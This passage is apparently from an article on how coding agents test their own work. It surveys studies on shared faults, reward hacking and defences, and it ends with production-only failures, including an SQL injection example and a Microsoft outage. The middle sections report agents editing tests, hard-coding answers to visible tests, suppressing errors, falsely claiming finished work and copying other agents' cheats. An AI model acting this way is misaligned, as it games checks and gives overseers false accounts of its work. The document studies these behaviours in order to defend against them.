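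An agent that has just written some code doesn't have that warning. In a second version of the task, the models first had to judge whether the program was correct. On average, they recognised a fault and exposed it with a correct test 49.9% of the time. GPT-5 nano fell from 52.0% to 17.9%, but Claude Opus 4.6 fell only from 79.8% to 75.1%. This suggests that strong models can examine faulty code without simply accepting it, but the benchmark didn't test them on code they had just written in the same conversation.

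Bansal and colleagues also examined whether a test helps a model repair the fault. The models repaired 47.6% of the programs when they knew only that a bug existed, 45.9% with a test supplied from the first task and 41.6% when they had to write their own test during the repair. On average, tests slightly lowered the repair rate because many of them were wrong or missed the fault. When both the supplied test and the model's own test were valid, models repaired 57.8% with the supplied test and 64.2% with their own, practically the same as the 63.9% they repaired without a test.

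The supplied tests also came from models. Their quality varied from model to model much as it had in the first task, so each model probably received a test it had written in an earlier step. VIBEPASS therefore doesn't compare self-testing with testing by a person or a different model, so its result doesn't show that a model needs no outside tester.

Haeri and Ghelichi (2026) tested newer models in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*. They wrote small Python tasks, each with a short ticket that leaves out some of the rules. For example, one ticket asks for a program that limits a number to a range but doesn't cover the case where the lower bound is above the upper one. A model wrote the program from the ticket. A model acting as tester then wrote tests without using the code, and a hidden set of hand-written tests determined whether the program was correct.

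Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 48 programs for the eight main tasks, and 30 of them were faulty. Sonnet 4.6 wrote all the tests. When it worked from the ticket alone, its tests caught none of the 30. When it was also told to try invalid inputs and edge cases, they caught 18. When it also received the full list of rules, they caught all 30.

Claude Opus 4.8 wrote fewer faulty programs, but they were harder for the tester to catch. Tests written from the ticket, with the reminder about edge cases, caught only 2 of 11. A likely reason is that a better programmer handles the obvious cases, so the remaining faults concern rules that nobody would guess from the ticket. In a separate run, GPT-5.3-codex wrote both the programs and the tests, and caught 16 of its 18 faulty programs without seeing the rules. Gemini 3.5 Flash caught 20 of 24. The samples are small, but these are the closest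 results here to a recent model checking its own work with the code hidden, and they are far better than the rates from Luxembourg.

Haeri and Ghelichi designed the tickets to be incomplete, so the high fault rates are weak evidence about ordinary tasks. On eight other tasks with clearly described algorithms, they found no faults in 45 valid programs. For strong models, missing requirements may now be a bigger source of error than misread ones. Hiding the code can't supply a requirement the ticket lacks.

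A tester that has to guess the rules can also reject correct code. One task was to turn a positive number into an Excel column name (1 becomes A, 2 becomes B). Without the rules, the tester tried 0 and expected an error in all three runs, but the reference program returns an empty string. On three tasks of this kind, tests written without the rules wrongly rejected correct code in 33% of checks. A self-testing loop would then change correct code to meet a requirement the model had invented.

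### Why independent authors make the same mistakes

Software engineers studied shared mistakes long before language models existed. In the 1970s, researchers proposed N-version programming, in which several teams separately write versions of the same program and the system uses the majority answer. If each of three versions fails on one input in a thousand, and the failures are independent, at least two fail on only about three inputs in a million.

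John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently in 1986. They had 27 students at two universities each write a Pascal program, without communicating with each other, that decides from a set of radar points whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 trial cases and then ran on a million random inputs. Different programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict, and a later analysis traced most of this overlap to a few kinds of mistakes, mainly in the geometry.

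*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with coding agents and the original specification. The researchers combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 configurations, each of which produced one program. Of these, 48 passed the 200 trial cases, and 27 of the 48 made no mistakes on the million inputs. Two or more of the other 21 failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the roughly 115 expected by chance given their individual failure rates.

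One geometric mistake explained most of this. The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, which requires finding the smallest circle that contains all three. Many programs instead used the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger. For the points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 0.5), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 2, while the circle through all three has a radius of 4.25. If the given radius is 3, the points fit, but the faulty programs answer that they don't. A tester that made the same mistake would expect the wrong answer, even if it had never seen the code.

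Changing the agent system reduced identical failures only modestly. When two programs both had failures, they failed on exactly the same inputs in 65% of pairs from the same agent system and 55% of pairs from different systems. The programs from Codex, which ran OpenAI's GPT-5 models, had no failures, so using a more capable model avoided the shared mistake.

Majority voting still helped, cutting the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. However, one very bad program accounts for more than half of the single-program average, and two better ones can outvote it. The share with no failures improved less, from 56% of single programs to 68% of groups.

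A larger study looked at which differences between authors matter most. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models solve 224 contest-style problems in five programming languages with three styles of prompt. For two programs that fail *F₁* and *F₂* of *T* tests, independence predicts:

expected shared failures = *F₁* × *F₂* / *T*

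Two programs that fail 6 and 5 of the same 30 tests would share one failure on average if their failures were independent. In the experiment, about 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected by chance on ordinary inputs, and about 72% did on edge cases, where an independent check would be most useful.

The researchers then combined programs in groups of three and compared the gain from majority voting with the gain that independent failures would have produced:

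| What the programs had in common | All three the same | At least two different |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 27% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Style of prompt | 41% | 44% |

Using a different model helped most, but delivered less than half the benefit of true independence. Changing the prompt did little. The pairing of GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash did best, at 59%. No combination was more reliable than the best single model. The study didn't include the largest models of its time, and stronger models tended to share fewer failures with the others.

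These experiments compare programs with programs, so they are indirect evidence about tests. To write a test's expected answer, a model has to solve the same problem as the program, and it will often find the same inputs hard. But the program and the test can both be wrong about an input and still give different answers. If the correct answer is 8, the program returns 7 and the test expects 9, the test fails and at least reveals a disagreement. The overlap in failures therefore overstates how many mistakes would pass unnoticed, except in programs like the missile interceptor, whose answers are mostly yes or no, so two wrong answers usually match.

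### Choosing a more independent tester

The easiest measure is to write the tests in a fresh session that has the task description and the function's name and inputs, but not its code. In the Luxembourg experiment, this raised detection from 14% to 25%. The faulty share of accepted patches changes less. On the easy task from the earlier calculation, where 70 of 100 attempts are correct, that share is 27% when tests reject 14% of faulty attempts and 24% when they reject 25%. Both shares would be lower in practice, because the experiment used only hard faults. Still, a fresh session takes almost no extra effort, so there is little reason not to use one.

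Writing the tests first has the same advantage, since there is no code to copy. In a single conversation, though, a model that misreads the task while writing the tests may then write code that repeats the mistake. *On the risk of coding before testing* didn't examine this, because its tests and code came from separate sessions. Haeri and Ghelichi tried a related process with GPT-5.3-codex, in which the model thinks through the requirements, writes tests, writes the program and then repairs both together. It produced correct programs 72% of the time, compared with 50% for a single attempt without tests. Tests written from the ticket with a reminder about edge cases also reached 72%. The model could change a correct test to match faulty code, however, so writing tests first helps more if the agent can't edit them afterwards.

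Using a different model is better still, preferably one from another company and at least as capable as the one that wrote the code. The results of Nogueira and colleagues suggest that it will catch some mistakes that a second session with the same model would miss, but will miss many of the same edge cases. Both models also work from the same ticket. If the ticket leaves out a rule, they may disagree about what the rule should be, which is a useful warning, or both may miss it.

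There is little direct evidence about human testers. *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026) reports that model-written tests caught 20 of 29 real Python bugs, while human-written tests caught only 5. But the model had seen a description of each bug and the change that fixed it, whereas the human tests were general and mostly written before anyone knew about the bug. The comparison shows that models are good at writing a regression test once somebody has diagnosed the problem, but not whether models or humans are better at finding problems in new code.

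In Knight and Leveson's experiment, students working separately also made the same mistakes, so having a person write the tests doesn't guarantee that they will catch the model's errors. But unlike a model that sees only the ticket, a person may know the missing rule or can ask the customer about it. They can use that knowledge without writing tests or reading code. An agent can propose inputs with expected results, and someone who knows the business can check the results. This check covers the part of the tests that Hamidi and colleagues found weakest, since the models often chose an input that could expose a bug and then wrote down the wrong expected result.

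## When the loop passes the check without fixing the fault

A self-testing loop can go wrong even with a good test. Suppose the shop's suite includes an order of 100 euros with the correct expected result of 90, and the test fails. The agent can correct the comparison in the code, but it can also make the test pass without fixing the fault, and a loop that stops on a passing test will end in either case. If the right repair is too hard for the agent, or the task is impossible, the agent can pass the test only in the second way.

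Training can make models more likely to pass a check without fixing the fault. Developers train coding models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the behaviour that scores well becomes more likely. NIST, the US standards institute, explains that developers have to design these tasks carefully, because a model may otherwise settle on an unintended solution that scores highly. This is called reward hacking. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that reward hacking becomes harder to reduce as models advance, and that the company was fixing or removing training tasks that encourage misbehaviour.

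### Four kinds of false pass

An agent can alter the test, for instance by changing the expected price from 90 to 100. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) calls this test-oracle tampering, a term that also covers changes to sample data, saved reference outputs and the markers that make a test tool skip a test. The fault remains in the code, but the test no longer exposes it.

An agent can also fit the code to the test cases it can see. If the tests cover orders of 99.99, 100 and 150 euros, it could hard-code the results for those three amounts without writing a discount rule, whereas the earlier patch with `total > 99` at least attempted one.

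Suppressing an error removes the symptom but can leave the fault in place. *FrogNano* (2026), which describes the training of a small coding agent, counts a patch as reward hacking if it catches errors so broadly that it hides the reported failure without addressing the cause. A checkout page patched this way might stop crashing but charge the wrong price. Loops that work from production logs are especially vulnerable to this problem.

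Finally, an agent can report work it did not do, such as a test run that never happened. A false report can pass the check only if the loop relies on the agent's account instead of running the tests itself.

### When the test really is wrong

Sometimes changing the test is the right repair. If the shop's test at 100 euros wrongly expects 100, an agent is right to change the number to 90 and correct the code. In the list of edited lines, this looks much like tampering, because a number in a test file has changed. Only the shop's rule shows which number is right. An agent that is allowed to edit both the test and the code but doesn't have the rule must guess, as the model does in LLMLOOP's fourth loop.

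Whether the agent discloses that it changed a test also matters. *Truthgate* (2026) gave a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, repair tasks with two contradictory tests. In nine of the 12 runs without a rule against editing tests, the model changed the contradictory test and declared the task done. It disclosed the change in its report all nine times. A check based only on the file changes would have labelled all nine as false claims of success.

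*DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark for deception, distinguishes deception from implementation errors by what the agent knew. If the agent saw only passing tests and reported them accurately, a fault that hidden tests find later is an implementation error. Deception requires evidence that the agent knew about a failure, unfinished work or a missing check, and claimed otherwise. Better tests help with honest mistakes, but when an agent knowingly misreports, someone also needs to check its claims.

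### How often agents cheat on impossible tasks

On an ordinary task, it's hard to tell cheating from a poor repair. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided this problem by making the tests impossible to pass honestly. They took tasks from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming problems, and either changed one expected result or added a test that contradicted an existing one. They told the agents to follow the task description and leave the tests alone, so any agent that passed had broken the rules.

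OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed result and 54% of those with contradictory tests. It passed only 2.9% of the short problems with one changed result. On short problems with contradictory tests, its pass rate fell from 92% under a loose prompt to 1% under a strict one that told it to stop and explain any flawed test. On SWE-bench, the strict prompt lowered the rate only from 66% to 54%.

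Letting models submit several times with feedback also increased cheating. Averaged over all the models, it raised the cheating rate on the contradictory tasks from 33% to 38%, and the pass rate on the original SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%.

Anthropic runs its own test with impossible coding problems and publishes the results in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The figures below come from two summaries of the 2026 cards, *Reward Hacking* and an article by the technology site All Things How.

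| Model | Cheating rate, default | With a prompt against cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% |

Opus 4.7 cheated as often as Opus 4.6 by default, but the prompt reduced its cheating much more. An explicit rule in the goal is therefore worth adding for teams that use such a model.

Newer models cheat less. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a December report that found the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. In November, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) described results from an unfinished benchmark of tasks that tempt a model to take a forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in about 10% of runs, and the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5, in about 30%.

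Some of that improvement may be specific to tests. In one of the tasks where Fable 5.2 still cheated, adding a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour lowered its cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line barely affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1 (57% to 53%). peralice calls the work very tentative, but if signs of a test make a model cheat less, benchmark results will understate how often it cheats in a company's repository.

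Impossible tasks also can't show how often agents cheat when an honest solution exists. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 larger projects that are possible, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The agents saw tests for each feature separately, while held-out tests combined the same features. For a database, for example, a visible test might join two tables, and a held-out test might join them, group the results and filter the groups. Nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests, but Claude Code's pass rate was 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the held-out ones. The largest gap in any run was 21 points for projects with under 10,000 lines of code and 100 points for those with over 25,000.

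SpecBench counts this whole gap as reward hacking, which is too broad. One agent did write a 2,900-line "compiler" that only stored answers to the visible tests, but others built features that worked alone and failed together, which programmers also do by accident. DecepEval's standard would class many of these failures as implementation errors. The gap better measures how far visible tests can overstate a large program's quality than how often agents cheat.

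### False reports of finished work

Many developers read an agent's final report more closely than its code, if they read the code at all. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from real sessions against the record of what the agent had done and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them.

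In a separate set of 339 such claims, which agents had admitted after users challenged them, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong branch and the pull request was unchanged. Another reported that production was "deployed and healthy" when the healthy version was the old one. The tests and the health check were real, but they didn't show that the changes had reached the pull request or production.

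Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2% of 8,600 real sessions, a much lower rate than Yang and colleagues reported. The results are compatible because Yang and colleagues counted any unsupported statement, while Zhang counted only severe cases. In one severe case, an agent deleted a failing test it couldn't convert to a new format, noted the removal in its reasoning and then told the user it had converted the tests.

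Agents that review code overstate their work as well. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues asked 12 agents to review collections of files (*Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, 2026). In two-thirds of the runs, the agent left some files unopened, and in about four out of five of those runs it didn't tell the user. When agents skipped files without saying so, they missed planted defects almost twice as often as when they opened every file. A second agent may therefore report no defects because it never opened the faulty file.

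An agent's admission of failure is more believable than its claim of completion. *AgentSWE* (2026) compared agents' final reports with the records of their work. Nine reports contained unsupported claims, and in all nine the agent said it had completed the task. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports in which the agent admitted partial completion or failure. In one unsupported report, GPT-5.6 Sol vouched for a program without having run the final version.

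Anthropic's figures suggest rapid progress here too. According to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), the June system card puts the rate of dishonest code summaries at 4.6% for Fable 5 and 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says the new model is less likely than its predecessors to falsely claim it has completed a task. But peralice found that Fable 5.2 had made false statements about its own solutions, citing numbers that differed from those in its code. The statements were convincing enough that peralice at first mistook the grader's correct alarms for errors.

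### How cheating spreads between agents

These studies all measured agents working alone, but companies increasingly run many agents on the same code. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether cheating spreads from one agent to another. The 17 experiments used six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. Each agent got an ImpossibleBench problem in which one test expected the wrong result. The instructions forbade changing the tests or writing code for particular test inputs, and told agents to stop and explain why if they couldn't complete the task.

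Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. When Luna agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 that shared a file with everyone's code from the previous round. The system labelled code in the file "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Even in the first round, when the file was empty, 33% of the team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which said the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. With that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated. Without it, only 4 of 68 team agents with an empty file did. A goal such as "all tests pass" gives an agent much the same message.

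Rejecting a cheat didn't stop it from influencing other agents. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated. The rejected code still showed them a way to pass. Cheating also carried over to a new problem in the same conversation, where 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty file. When a new agent took over with only the first one's notes, the difference nearly disappeared (39% and 32%). This is one reason to start each task in a loop with an empty conversation.

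Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours, without labels, and one planted agent cheated in every round. Where the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Where they warned that the test was faulty, the share was 12% at that point. Across the networks, 44% of agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Vaid planted only one cheater per network, so part of that difference could come from problems on which agents were more likely to cheat anyway. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

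These rates apply to tasks that no program could pass without cheating, and they depend heavily on the model. When the models could see one accepted cheat, GPT-4.1's rate rose from 9% to 86%, and GPT-5.6 Terra's rose from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 runs. But Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, and cites work by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

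### What the defences stop

For bug fixes, Anthropic recommends writing a failing test first. The agent reproduces the bug as a test and confirms that it fails for the expected reason. The developer commits the test before the agent changes the code. A test that fails on the faulty program can't just be a copy of that program's output, so this order avoids the main problem with tests that an agent writes after the code. Anthropic goes too far in calling such a test, if the agent couldn't rewrite it, "proof the bug is gone", because a wrong fix such as `total > 99` also passes the test at 100 euros. SWE-bench tasks also have such tests, which the agents can't access, yet in the studies described earlier, 8 to 20% of the patches that passed them were wrong.

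The failing test is useful only if it stays unchanged. Anthropic suggests a hook that blocks edits to test files during a repair, or a reviewer who rejects any change to them. In ImpossibleBench, making the tests read-only prevented models from cheating by editing them, without reducing ordinary performance as hiding the tests did. It helped most with Claude Opus 4.1, because Claude models cheated mainly by changing tests. OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods, and locking the test files doesn't prevent a model from writing code just to fit the tests. Sample data and test settings stored elsewhere also remain editable unless the team locks them too.

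Locking the tests can also leave an agent stuck when a test is wrong, so the agent needs a permitted way to stop. When Zhong and colleagues let agents end a run by asking for human help, GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and that of OpenAI's o3 fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. In *Truthgate*, an explicit instruction to report failure may have helped. With edits forbidden and the instruction "If the tests cannot all pass, say so", the model reported failure in all 12 runs. Without that instruction, it declared the task done in 4 of 12 runs, although it disclosed the problem each time.

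Held-out tests make it much harder to fit code to the checks. *EvilGenie* (2025), another benchmark for reward hacking, removes a random 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten, and doesn't tell the agent. Hiding all the tests in ImpossibleBench cut successful cheating to nearly zero, but performance on the original tasks also fell. The drop in cheating was almost inevitable, because an agent can hardly match a wrong answer it has never seen. SpecBench gives better evidence that held-out tests find problems in realistic work. Its tests combine features in new ways, whereas a random sample of existing cases will tend to have the same gaps as the rest. A test is no longer held out once the loop sends its failures back to the agent. A team can avoid this by running the held-out tests once, at the end, and Vaid recommends that a system label work as accepted only after it passes them.

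A rerun checks the agent's claims by restoring the original tests and running them on the final code in a clean environment on a separate machine. Ordinary CI does only part of this, because it normally uses the test files in the pull request, including any the agent has altered. *Truthgate* reruns the original tests outside the agent's control and logs every file the agent writes. A rerun would also have executed the final file that GPT-5.6 Sol never ran. Most of the evidence for reruns comes from cases like this, and there is no good estimate of how many faults reruns prevent.

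A language model can check for problems the tests miss, with mixed results. In ImpossibleBench, language-model monitors caught 86 to 89% of the cheating on short problems but only 42 to 65% on SWE-bench tasks. A detector by Yang and colleagues compares each claim in a report with the record of the work. It found 87% of the false or unsupported claims, and 91% of its flags were correct.

Even a genuine rerun in a realistic environment misses faults that the test case doesn't trigger. *Agentic loops don't fix lying agents* (gyorgy, 2026) describes three faults that a coding agent introduced into a tool for setting up cloud services. In one, the agent wrote a comment saying that a separate job would create the databases, but never wrote the job. In another, it passed on database passwords that nothing used. Both got through the automatic checks and failed when gyorgy deployed the system to a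 real cloud account. In the third, the agent's code set up web traffic for only the first of a user's services. This fault got through the deployment as well, because the test project had only one service. gyorgy's regression test now deploys more than one.

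## Defects that appear only after release

Every test environment differs from production in some way, as gyorgy's one-service test project did. Test environments usually have one user, a small and tidy database, and stand-ins for outside services. A self-testing loop can respond only to failures that happen in its test environment, so code can meet the loop's goal and still fail the first time production traffic is heavy.

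### What a test environment lacks

The most familiar of these defects is code that can't handle the production load. Suppose the shop wants to catch duplicate orders, and an agent writes a function that compares each order with every other one. The test database holds 100 orders, so the function makes 4,950 comparisons and finishes at once. The live database holds a million orders, which require about 500 billion comparisons. At ten million comparisons a second, one run would take about 14 hours. A test that checks only the answer passes, because the function gives the right answer on both databases.

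Simultaneous requests cause faults that are harder to reproduce. The shop sends out vouchers that each take 20 euros off one order. The agent's code looks up whether the customer has already used the voucher, takes off the 20 euros and then records the voucher as used. A test that redeems the same voucher twice in a row passes, because the second attempt finds it marked as used. But if the customer places two orders in two browser windows at nearly the same moment, the steps can overlap:

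| Step | Order A | Order B | Voucher in the database |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | looks up the voucher | | unused |
| 2 | | looks up the voucher | unused |
| 3 | takes off 20 euros, records the use | | used |
| 4 | | takes off 20 euros, records the use | used |

Programmers call this a race condition. It happens only if the second lookup falls in the few milliseconds between the first lookup and the update, so an agent could run its tests a thousand times without seeing it. The usual fix is to have the database check and update the voucher in a single step.

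A live database also contains records that earlier versions of the program wrote under different rules. If the shop stored order totals as text until 2019, a report that applies `total >= 100` to an order from 2018 will crash, because Python does not allow `>=` between text and a number. An agent that fills the test database by running the current code will not create such a record.

Outside systems fail in ways that stand-ins rarely imitate. For example, a payment provider might charge a customer's card, but its reply might get lost. If the shop's code then stops waiting and tries again, the customer pays twice. A test whose stand-in always answers at once, like the `PGPASSWORD` test, never runs the retry code. Programmers can prevent the double charge by giving each payment a unique number and reusing it on retries, so that the provider can detect the repeat.

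Tests can miss permission errors that block access the code needs, as well as errors that give users too much access. Tests often run under an account with full permissions, and the code then fails in production because its account there can't write to a certain folder. Giving users too much access is more dangerous. If every test logs in as the customer who placed the order, the tests will pass even when anyone can see any order by changing the number in the web address. The Django patch for the "Save as new" button passed for a similar reason, since no test tried a user with only some of the permissions.

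Attackers look for cases the tests don't cover. For example, if the code accepts negative quantities, which no honest customer would enter, an attacker could put a 150-euro item in the basket along with minus one of a 140-euro item and pay 10 euros.

A team can reproduce some of these conditions in its tests by simulating heavy traffic, copying old records with the personal details removed, or making a stand-in time out. An agent can do most of this work if its goal includes it. But somebody has to think of the condition first, and the simulation has to resemble production in the respect that matters.

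### Security flaws in patches that pass their tests

An ordinary test checks that a feature does what it should. A security flaw usually lets the program do something extra, and the feature itself keeps working. Suppose the shop's staff search for orders by customer name, and an agent builds the database query by pasting the name into it:

```
query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
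```

A test that searches for the name Smith returns Smith's orders and passes. If someone types `' OR '1'='1` instead, the quotation mark ends the name early, and the database treats the rest as part of the query. The condition is then true for every row, so the search returns everybody's orders. This attack, SQL injection, is decades old, and a linter with security rules would probably flag the line that builds the query. Linters are much less likely to detect a missing permission check, because their rules don't specify who should see what.

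*Are AI-Generated Fixes Secure?* (Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee, 2025) was an early attempt to measure the problem. It compared developers' own fixes for more than 20,000 GitHub issues with patches from Llama 3.3 70B, a language model working without tools. The model introduced nearly nine times as many new vulnerabilities as the developers did. Three agent systems also introduced vulnerabilities, particularly those with more freedom to decide how to work. Insecure patches were more common when the issue left out certain kinds of information. Llama 3.3 came out in 2024, so the ninefold difference is now mainly of historical interest. The result about missing information is probably more relevant today, because even a stronger model lacks requirements that nobody has written down, such as who may see an order.

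*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (December 2025) describes SusVibes, a later benchmark of 200 feature requests from real open-source projects. Human programmers had once built each feature with a vulnerability. An agent had to build it again, and the researchers ran separate tests for whether the new version worked and whether it was secure. With Claude Sonnet 4, the agent produced working code in 61% of tasks, but code that was both working and secure in only 10.5%. About five in six working solutions had a security flaw. Adding hints about possible vulnerabilities to the request didn't solve the problem.

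People had already made mistakes on these tasks, so the figure is weak evidence of how often an ordinary change is insecure. Claude Sonnet 4 is also several generations behind the current models. The experiment does establish that functional tests are a very poor filter for security flaws. In the earlier formula, *d* can be reasonably high for wrong results and close to zero for security flaws in the same patch. A separate security review, like the one in Claude Code's own release process, can find flaws that the functional tests don't cover.

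### Staged release and rollback

Nobody can list every condition in advance, so teams also check new versions in production while few people depend on them. In a staged release, the team first sends the change to its own employees or a small share of users. It compares their errors and response times with those of users still on the old version, and widens the release in steps if the two groups look the same. If the new version does worse, the team rolls back, restoring the previous version. It can also put the new code behind a feature flag, a setting that turns the code off without another release.

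Sending a small share of requests to the new version first works very well for common faults. Suppose a service handles 100 million requests a day and a fault affects one request in 1,000. If everyone gets the new version at once, about 100,000 requests fail on the first day. If the team first sends only 10,000 requests to the new version, it can expect to see about ten failures and roll back before the fault reaches everyone. The chance of seeing no failures in those 10,000 requests is about 1 in 22,000.

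Rarer faults can slip through, and there is a simple way to calculate how rare they have to be. Let *p* be the chance that a request fails, and assume that requests fail independently of each other. The chance that *n* requests all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean run satisfies:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

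*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If *n* requests run without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, a shortcut known as the rule of three. At any higher rate, a clean run would have less than a 5% chance of happening. After 10,000 requests without a failure, the bound is 3 in 10,000. At 100 million requests a day, that is up to 30,000 failures a day, though the true number may well be zero.

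| Share of traffic on the new version for one day | Requests without a failure | Failures a day that the result still allows at full traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1% | 1 million | 300 |
| 10% | 10 million | 30 |
| 100% | 100 million | 3 |

The calculation also assumes that later requests will be like the ones so far. Ten thousand requests on a quiet Tuesday morning provide no evidence about how the code will handle the Christmas rush, old records that nobody opened that day, or the failure of an outside service that was working at the time. They also provide no evidence about how it will handle attackers, who choose their requests deliberately. An attacker who knows about a flaw that only one request in a billion would trigger by chance can trigger it every time.

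Monitoring also misses defects that cause no visible failure. If a discount should apply from 100 euros but the code checks `total > 100`, a customer whose order comes to exactly 100 euros pays 10 euros too much, and the server records a successful sale. If one order in 5,000 comes to exactly 100 euros, about two of the first 10,000 customers overpay, while the monitoring shows 10,000 requests without errors. Like a test, monitoring needs a correct oracle to detect this defect. The shop could set up an alert for any order of 100 euros or more that goes through at full price, but whoever writes the alert has to know that the discount includes orders of exactly 100 euros.

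Rolling back restores the earlier version of the program but doesn't undo what the faulty version did. A shop that charged customers twice still has to refund them, and a deleted record comes back only if there is a backup. If the faulty version saved data in a new format, the old version may crash when it reads that data. Rollback is easiest in the first hours or days. After a few months, other changes depend on the faulty one, and people may not suspect a change that has run for so long.

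### A fault that waited from July to November

Microsoft had this problem in November 2026. 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* dates the outage from 16:20 UTC on 12 November to 16:10 the next day. During that time, most users couldn't open their mailboxes in Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service. Parts of Teams, SharePoint, the Copilot assistant and several security products also failed because they rely on it. According to Microsoft's (2026) final report, published on 20 November, no queued business email was lost, but some delayed messages to consumer mailboxes that had been inactive for more than 30 days expired.

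The fault was in a July Windows update made specifically for the gateway servers that pass connections on to Exchange Online and other services. Citing Microsoft's preliminary account, Constantin (2026) reports in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* that the update had passed load testing and then run worldwide for more than three months without trouble. Under heavy load, it caused lock contention, in which parts of a program wait for a lock that lets only one of them use some shared data at a time. A machine with more processor cores runs more parts of the program at once, so more of them can be waiting for the same lock. On the gateway servers, the contention used up the processor and memory until the machine stopped responding.

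Microsoft's load tests had focused on weaker machines with fewer cores, where the queue for the lock was less of a problem. The fault was worse on stronger hardware, so coping on a weak machine did not show that the program would cope on a strong one. The simulated traffic was also unrealistic, according to Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive vice president whose explanation appears in Bloomberg's *Bug Behind Microsoft Outage Lurked Undetected in Data Centres Since July* (2026). Microsoft had tested for the right condition, heavy load, but the hardware and traffic in the tests differed from production in ways that mattered.

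Three conditions then coincided on 12 November: some of the gateway's capacity was out of service, Teams traffic had moved onto the same gateway, and North American use was at its daily peak. Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) describes the Teams move, about 15 hours before the outage, as routine. Microsoft's two reports give different causes for the missing capacity. In the preliminary report, Microsoft put the loss at nearly 14% and blamed an unrelated problem from the day before. In the final report, it attributed the loss to planned maintenance. Microsoft says the servers would normally have handled all three conditions together.

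The system's own protection then spread the failure by moving traffic from unresponsive servers to healthy ones, which pushed them toward the same fault. If traffic is spread evenly, losing 14% of the servers adds about 16% to the load on each of the others, and losing 80% leaves each remaining server with five times its normal load. According to Constantin, more than 80% of the gateway servers were unresponsive within two hours. Barriers that should have kept the failure within one region didn't work, and Office Watch noted on 16 November that Microsoft hadn't yet explained why.

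Microsoft had the usual means of undoing a change, including rollback, staged release and feature flags. Lamanna said these couldn't quickly reverse this change because it was several months old. Engineers had to find the defect and then wrote an update that returned the Windows code to its earlier behaviour. They had to restart the affected servers before installing the update and again to activate it. In the meantime, waiting traffic overwhelmed servers as soon as they came back. The engineers began to install the update at 07:20 UTC on Friday, 15 hours after the outage started, and brought the servers back in batches.

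This case shows the limits of the 3/*n* calculation. A service with 100 million requests a day handles ten billion in 100 days. If none fail, the upper bound is about one failure a month, but that bound applies only to the conditions of those 100 days. The calculation also assumes that failures are independent, and in November each failed server made the next failure more likely.

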